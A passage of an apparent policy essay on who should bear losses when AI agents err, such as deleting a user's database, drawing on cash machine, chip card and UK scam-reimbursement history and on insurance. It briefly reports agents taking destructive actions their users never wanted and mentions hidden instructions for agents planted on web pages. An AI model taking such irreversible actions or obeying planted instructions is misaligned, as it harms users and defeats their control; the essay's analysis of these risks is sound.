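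The answers also call for caution because the question, "How much extra would you be willing to pay for Gen-AI-related coverage?", specified no limit or exclusions, so respondents could have had any policy in mind. They answered in percentages of their company's current insurance costs. A company that spends $30,000 a year on insurance and would pay 10% more is offering $3,000, but in the earlier example, covering a user's database against a $200,000 loss cost over $10,000 a year, even without the risk of a shared fault. Many of the businesses that want cover might turn it down once they saw the price.

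Fewer than 40% of the smallest businesses, those with up to 20 employees, were willing to pay at least 10% more, compared with over 70% of medium and large ones. Jia and colleagues suggest that small businesses may have less at stake, but they also have less money to survive an accident.

More than 60% of medium and large businesses believed their existing insurance policies covered generative AI. Some may be right, because silent coverage is common, but nobody checked the policies. A company that wrongly thinks it is insured could end up with neither coverage nor good backups.

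Companies that used generative AI more often, or that had suffered severe failures, were more interested in insurance. Insurers call this adverse selection. If the riskiest customers are the most likely to buy it, a premium based on the average customer will be too low. This gives insurers another reason to inspect safeguards before setting a price.

### Reported losses and measured spending

Jia and colleagues also asked which failures respondents had "experienced or heard about" when using generative AI at work. About 35% chose inaccurate or misleading information, 30% chose difficulty in connecting it to existing systems, and 29% chose inconsistent answers. The answers don't separate failures respondents experienced from those they only heard about, or show how much money each failure cost. The list of failures also left out deleted data and mistaken payments, so the survey doesn't measure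 how often agents cause such losses.

The closest thing to a report of actual precaution comes from a World Economic Forum article that Trout and colleagues cite. Some 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. Using a risky product less is a real precaution, but executives may remember a delay as prudence when a tight budget or staff shortage caused it. They may also have worried about errors because they feared losing customers or being embarrassed, so the figure doesn't show that liability caused the delay.

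None of the three surveys measured what companies spent on safeguards, and a company can say it takes agents seriously while leaving an all-purpose access token where an agent can find it. The companies that sell and run safeguards have better data. Railway could count how many customers turned on backups in the weeks after the PocketOS deletion. Supabase knows how many customers pay $100 a month or more for point-in-time recovery, and agent vendors may be able to see how many users switch off approval prompts. If a vendor raised its liability cap for some customers before others, its records could show whether the customers with more protection became less careful.

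## Evidence from earlier changes in who bears losses

Some older industries have moved losses from one party to another and recorded the results. The best records concern payment fraud. Payment fraud resembles an AI agent's mistake because several companies handle each transaction, and each controls a safeguard that the others can't add. The main difference is that criminals cause payment fraud and look for the weakest point in a system, whereas an agent can cause damage by accident, for example by deleting a database. The comparison is closer when a criminal hides instructions for agents on a web page.

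### Cash machines

In the early 1990s, American and British banks ran similar cash machines under different rules. Customers sometimes complained of "phantom withdrawals" they hadn't made. As the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson explains in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, US banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove fraud by the customer. British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault, and told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have taken the money.

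Some American customers abused the refund rule, but this cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year. Anderson credits the rule with promoting encryption and video cameras. A camera was much more valuable to a bank that had to prove who had made a withdrawal than to one that could blame the customer.

Blaming customers also kept British banks from learning about their own weaknesses. Branch staff turned complainants away, so the banks had no central record of complaints and couldn't follow patterns of fraud. Dishonest employees could steal with little risk of being noticed. Their thefts usually showed up as withdrawals near the victim's home, which banks took as a sign that the customer had been careless. In June 1992 a government minister said that errors affected at most two transactions a day out of three million. A lawsuit by hundreds of customers later pushed the estimate up to 1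 in 34,000, about 44 times as high.

The customers in that lawsuit had hired Anderson as an expert, and he doesn't compare overall fraud rates in the two countries. The American rule didn't make every bank careful. At least 1,000 US banks processed their own transactions, but by late 1990 only 300 of their processing centres had bought security modules, which hide customers' PINs from a bank's own programmers.

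When an AI agent deletes a user's database, the cloud provider can point out that the credentials were valid, much as British banks did with phantom withdrawals. If the provider had to compensate users unless it could prove they had approved the deletion, it would have good reason to keep clear records of approvals. False claims would be a bigger problem than they were for cash machines, because a database can be worth far more than a withdrawal and only its owner may know what was in it.

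Making customers bear losses also assumes that they know how to prevent them. *International Comparison of Bank Fraud Reimbursement* (Becker, Hutchings and colleagues) examined 30 bank contracts from 25 countries and found most had terms too vague to understand. Users of AI agents have a similar problem when a contract requires them to set "suitable" limits without defining "suitable".

### Chip cards

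Criminals can easily copy a payment card's magnetic stripe. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so copied data is almost useless, but the chip helps only if the shop has a terminal that can read it. Before October 2015, American card issuers generally bore the losses from counterfeit cards used in shops. The card networks then made shops without chip terminals bear the loss if the customer's card had a chip. The issuer still paid if both it and the shop had adopted chips, or if neither had, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

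The networks announced the change at least three years in advance. The Chicago Fed's *The U.S. Migration to EMV* (2015) described issuers and retailers spending millions of dollars to prepare. American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction* reports 160 million Visa chip cards in September 2015 and 521 million in June 2019. Excluding prepaid cards, chip purchases grew from less than 5% of in-person payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022.

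Fraud didn't fall as reliably as adoption rose. The Kansas City Fed separates its figures for ordinary debit cards into those for networks that traditionally use a PIN and those for networks that traditionally use a signature.

| Losses per $10,000 of in-person debit spending | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, PIN networks | $3.20 | $1.70 |
| Counterfeit cards, signature networks | $9.00 | $9.10 |
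| Lost or stolen cards, PIN networks | $1.10 | $1.60 |
| Lost or stolen cards, signature networks | $1.60 | $4.50 |

Criminals may have got around the chip by putting stolen data on fake cards with damaged chips, since a terminal might then read the magnetic stripe instead. A shop with a chip terminal met the rule's requirement even if the terminal still accepted stripes. The signature networks also stopped requiring signatures in 2018 without requiring PINs, which made it easier for a thief to use a stolen card. In France and Australia, counterfeit fraud cost only about 10 cents per $10,000 in 2021.

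Early reports were more encouraging. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* gave Mastercard's own figure after about a year. Counterfeit fraud on the signature networks fell to $6.60 per $10,000 in 2017, but the improvement had disappeared by 2021.

Some fraud also moved online, where a chip doesn't help. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* reports that total debit card fraud at large issuers rose from $7.80 per $10,000 in 2011 to about $17.60 in 2023. Online and other remote purchases accounted for 54% of the 2023 losses. Remote purchases grew from about 10% of debit transactions in 2009 to 34% in 2023, so online fraud would probably have increased even without chips.

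Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) found that merchants bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses soon after the shift, and expected the increase to shrink as more of them installed terminals. The increase did shrink on the PIN networks after 2017, but not on the signature networks. A party that a new rule doesn't mention can also end up paying more. Cardholders' share of all debit fraud losses rose from less than 2% in 2011 to 22% in 2023, although the chip rule didn't change what they owed. Prepaid cards account for part of the rise, and issuers may have become stricter about refunds.

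A similar rule could work for AI agents. Suppose a cloud provider offers access tokens limited to one project, but an agent vendor's product only works with tokens that give access to the whole account. The vendor would bear the loss if its agent deleted the wrong project. If the product supported narrow tokens but the provider didn't offer them, the provider would pay. Nobody would have to work out how much care was reasonable. The card networks could impose their rule without legislation because issuers and shops both needed access to the networks. A large cloud platform might have enough power to impose a similar rule.

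Such a rule would have to cover the ways around a safeguard as well as the safeguard. Until Railway extended its delay on deletions to the API, the API left a gap much like the one the magnetic stripe left.

### Bank-transfer scams

In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account. Ordinary security checks don't stop the payment because the bank receives a valid instruction from its real customer. These scams are therefore the closest match to an AI agent that uses valid credentials to do something its user never wanted.

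Britain used to rely mainly on a voluntary code. In 2023, payment firms that had signed it returned 68% of the money their customers lost to these scams, compared with 17% for most other firms. Since October 2024, the firm that sends the money has had to reimburse eligible customers up to £85,000 per claim and can recover half from the firm that received it. The sending firm can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who didn't take enough care, unless they were vulnerable. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, but only for payments within Britain.

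The 50% share gave receiving firms a new reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that firms had added monitoring, warnings, payment delays and specialist fraud teams. One firm that hadn't signed the old code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" and said its losses were about half what it had forecast.

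In the rule's first year, scam losses on the main transfer system were about 21%, or £73 million a year, below their 2023 level. The five firms that had received the most stolen money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. One would expect this if liability caused the improvement, since the firms with the highest rates had the most to lose. But firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, and Frontier Economics had no comparison group because the rule applied to every firm at once.

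The benefit also depends on how much fraud the rule pushed elsewhere:

| Yearly effect | £ million |
|---|---|
| Observed fall in scam losses | 73 |
| Extra costs for payment firms | 44 to 56 |
| Net benefit | 17 to 29 |
| Likely fall in scams that victims hadn't yet reported | 18 |
| Rise in international scams, which the rule doesn't cover | 39 |
| Net benefit if the rule caused all of that rise | -4 to 8 |

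Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is probably positive, because scams might have grown without the rule. It couldn't estimate how much of the increase in cryptocurrency scams the rule caused.

Payment Expert (2026) reports a less favourable figure from UK Finance, the industry's trade body, which recorded a 19% rise in these losses in 2025, to £576.4 million. The figures differ mostly because UK Finance includes more kinds of payment and dates a scam by when the firm closed the claim. Its 2025 total therefore contains many investment scams from before the rule.

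That explanation works less well for 2026. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that cases rose by 25% and losses by 22% in the first half of the year. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, which victims tend to notice quickly, so old cases probably don't explain most of the increase, and the first year's fall may not have lasted. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) also recorded £72.6 million in reimbursements for January to March, the highest quarterly total since the rule began.

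#### Whether customers became less careful

Economic theory predicts that customers who expect a refund will take less care. The regulator has seen no sign that people became significantly less cautious, and in the first 18 months firms rejected only about 3% of claims because the customer had been careless. But this rate depends on how strictly firms judge carelessness as well as how customers behave. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims for this reason while others rejected none, and several told Frontier Economics that the standard was hard to use. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the refund rule, so most had little reason to change their behaviour.

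The Payment Systems Regulator plans a consultation in December that will consider clearer guidance on how careful customers must be, with a decision in May 2027 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026). As more people learn about the rule, its effect on customers should become easier to test.

#### Dividing an agent's losses in half

Suppose a similar rule made the agent vendor and the cloud provider each pay half of the $200,000 loss in the earlier example. The provider would bear $100,000, more than four times the amount that would justify delaying deletions. But the user would have no financial reason to narrow the agent's credentials unless it could lose its claim by being careless. A £100 deduction would be far too small, because once the provider had added the delay, the user would have to bear about $143,000 of a loss before narrower credentials were worth their cost.

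The British cap of £85,000 affects incentives much less than the caps in AI contracts do, because more than 99% of reimbursable claims are below it.

The British rule also leaves out companies that could stop scams earlier. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) says that reimbursement helps victims but isn't stopping fraud, and calls for tougher duties on online platforms. Banks would benefit if other companies shared the cost, but 58% of cases in the first half of 2026 did begin online, and the Payment Systems Regulator agrees that technology and telecoms companies have to help. An even split between agent vendor and cloud provider would have the same weakness if it left out a model developer whose training could have prevented the deletion.

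Publicity had less effect than liability. The regulator began publishing large banks' fraud and reimbursement figures in 2023, and firms mainly used them to compare themselves with rivals. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that poor results drove customers away. Railway may have responded to publicity so quickly because a founder's account of losing a company's database is much more vivid than a table of results.

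### Insurers as a source of safety

Insurers have sometimes improved safety by learning from losses and sharing what they learned. Trout and colleagues point to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to address the new hazards of electricity. Its founder, William Merrill, had inspected wiring for the Chicago world's fair, and insurers paid him to test electrical products. They shared an interest in the results because a badly insulated wire could burn down a building insured by any of them. Manufacturers wanted approval because it made their products easier to sell.

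Nobody has separated the fires the laboratory prevented from those prevented by better wiring codes and materials, which were improving at the same time. Certification of AI agents follows the same idea, but unlike a lamp, an agent can change suddenly after it passes a test if its vendor updates the model.

#### The Closed Claims Project

In the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying malpractice claims that insurers had closed. *Adverse Respiratory Events in Anesthesia* (Caplan et al., 1990) found that breathing problems caused about a third of 1,541 claims. Reviewers judged that better monitoring, such as measuring the oxygen in patients' blood, would have prevented most of these injuries. Individual hospitals saw such accidents too rarely to notice the pattern.

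Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to reduce deaths sharply while making insurance easier to obtain. Its exact contribution is uncertain because the society adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986, before many of the project's main findings appeared, and drugs and training also improved. In a 1993 randomised trial by Moller and colleagues with more than 20,000 patients, oxygen monitors revealed more cases of low oxygen but didn't measurably reduce deaths or complications. Deaths under anaesthesia are so rare that even a trial of this size could have missed a real benefit.

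The same approach would suit claims over databases that AI agents delete. A single insurer might see only a few of these, but insurers that pooled their claims could find that one command or one kind of token caused most of the deletions.

#### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) examined documents that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers charged small businesses a flat rate, regardless of their security. Others adjusted the price according to a company's answers to a questionnaire, and some had so little data on claims that they based their prices on competitors' rates. An insurer that demands a thorough inspection risks losing customers to one that asks fewer questions.

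After ransomware claims surged in 2020 and 2021, insurers raised premiums sharply and often required multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password. Many companies probably adopted it partly because of their insurers, but they also had their own reasons to fear ransomware, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Lawyers can keep insurers and other companies from learning about an attack. For *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods and colleagues interviewed 69 experts and found that cyber insurers often appointed lawyers to direct the technical investigation. These lawyers frequently told investigators not to write formal reports or record recommended fixes, and restricted access to any documents that existed. The lawyers feared that victims would use the documents in court.

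Liability gave American banks a reason to collect evidence about cash machines, because they needed it to avoid paying refunds. After a cyberattack, however, liability gave companies a reason to avoid creating evidence, because a report on poor security mainly helps the people suing them. The Closed Claims Project avoided this problem by studying claims after they had ended. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured technical report before they settle a major AI claim. This requirement would help most if the report couldn't be used against the policyholder.

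### Where more liability didn't improve safety

The US military's health system offers an unusually good test of medical liability. Service members can't sue over negligent care they receive at military hospitals, but relatives treated there can. Service members can sue over negligent care at civilian hospitals. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared these groups and also studied military hospital closures, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health.

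Doctors' immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence suggestive. It implies that the threat of lawsuits led doctors to order some care that did little good. Doctors often can't tell which decision a court will blame, and they can easily point to extra tests in their defense. An AI agent vendor facing a vague legal standard might similarly add dozens of confirmation prompts that do little good but make the vendor look careful in court.

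Making someone else liable can also make the person with the most control less careful. A 1994 US law ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small aircraft at least 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) found that aircraft became less likely to have an accident once they passed that age, and that owners and pilots took more precautions. Their explanation is that people fly more carefully when they can't expect compensation from the manufacturer.

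This supports making users responsible for their agents' credentials and backups. It is a weaker argument for protecting vendors, because a manufacturer can do little about an aircraft it sold 18 years ago, while an agent vendor can change its product for every customer today.

### Conditions that made liability effective

Liability worked best when the party that paid controlled a useful safeguard. Receiving banks could close criminals' accounts, and shops could buy terminals. A cloud provider similarly controls its delete command, but not a model's tendency to use it.

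Someone also has to connect the loss to the party responsible. Every bank transfer identifies the sending and receiving firms, so Britain can divide the cost between them without an investigation. An agent's logs may identify the vendor and the cloud provider just as easily, without showing who was at fault. A fixed split removes the need to determine fault, but it sometimes charges a company that did nothing wrong.

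The party also needs enough money to cover the losses. Most British payment firms absorbed the cost of reimbursement, but for one the increase equalled 2.6% of its revenue. A small agent vendor might be unable to pay the claims from one faulty update.

Finally, the loss from payment fraud is an exact sum of money. A court or insurer has to estimate what a deleted database was worth, and people may not agree on any price for a lost place in a fitness class. Mistaken payments by agents therefore come closest to meeting all four conditions, since the amount is certain and the companies that handle the money are usually identifiable and able to pay. A rule that also required the agent vendor to share the loss would place part of it on a company that can add spending limits and confirmation steps.
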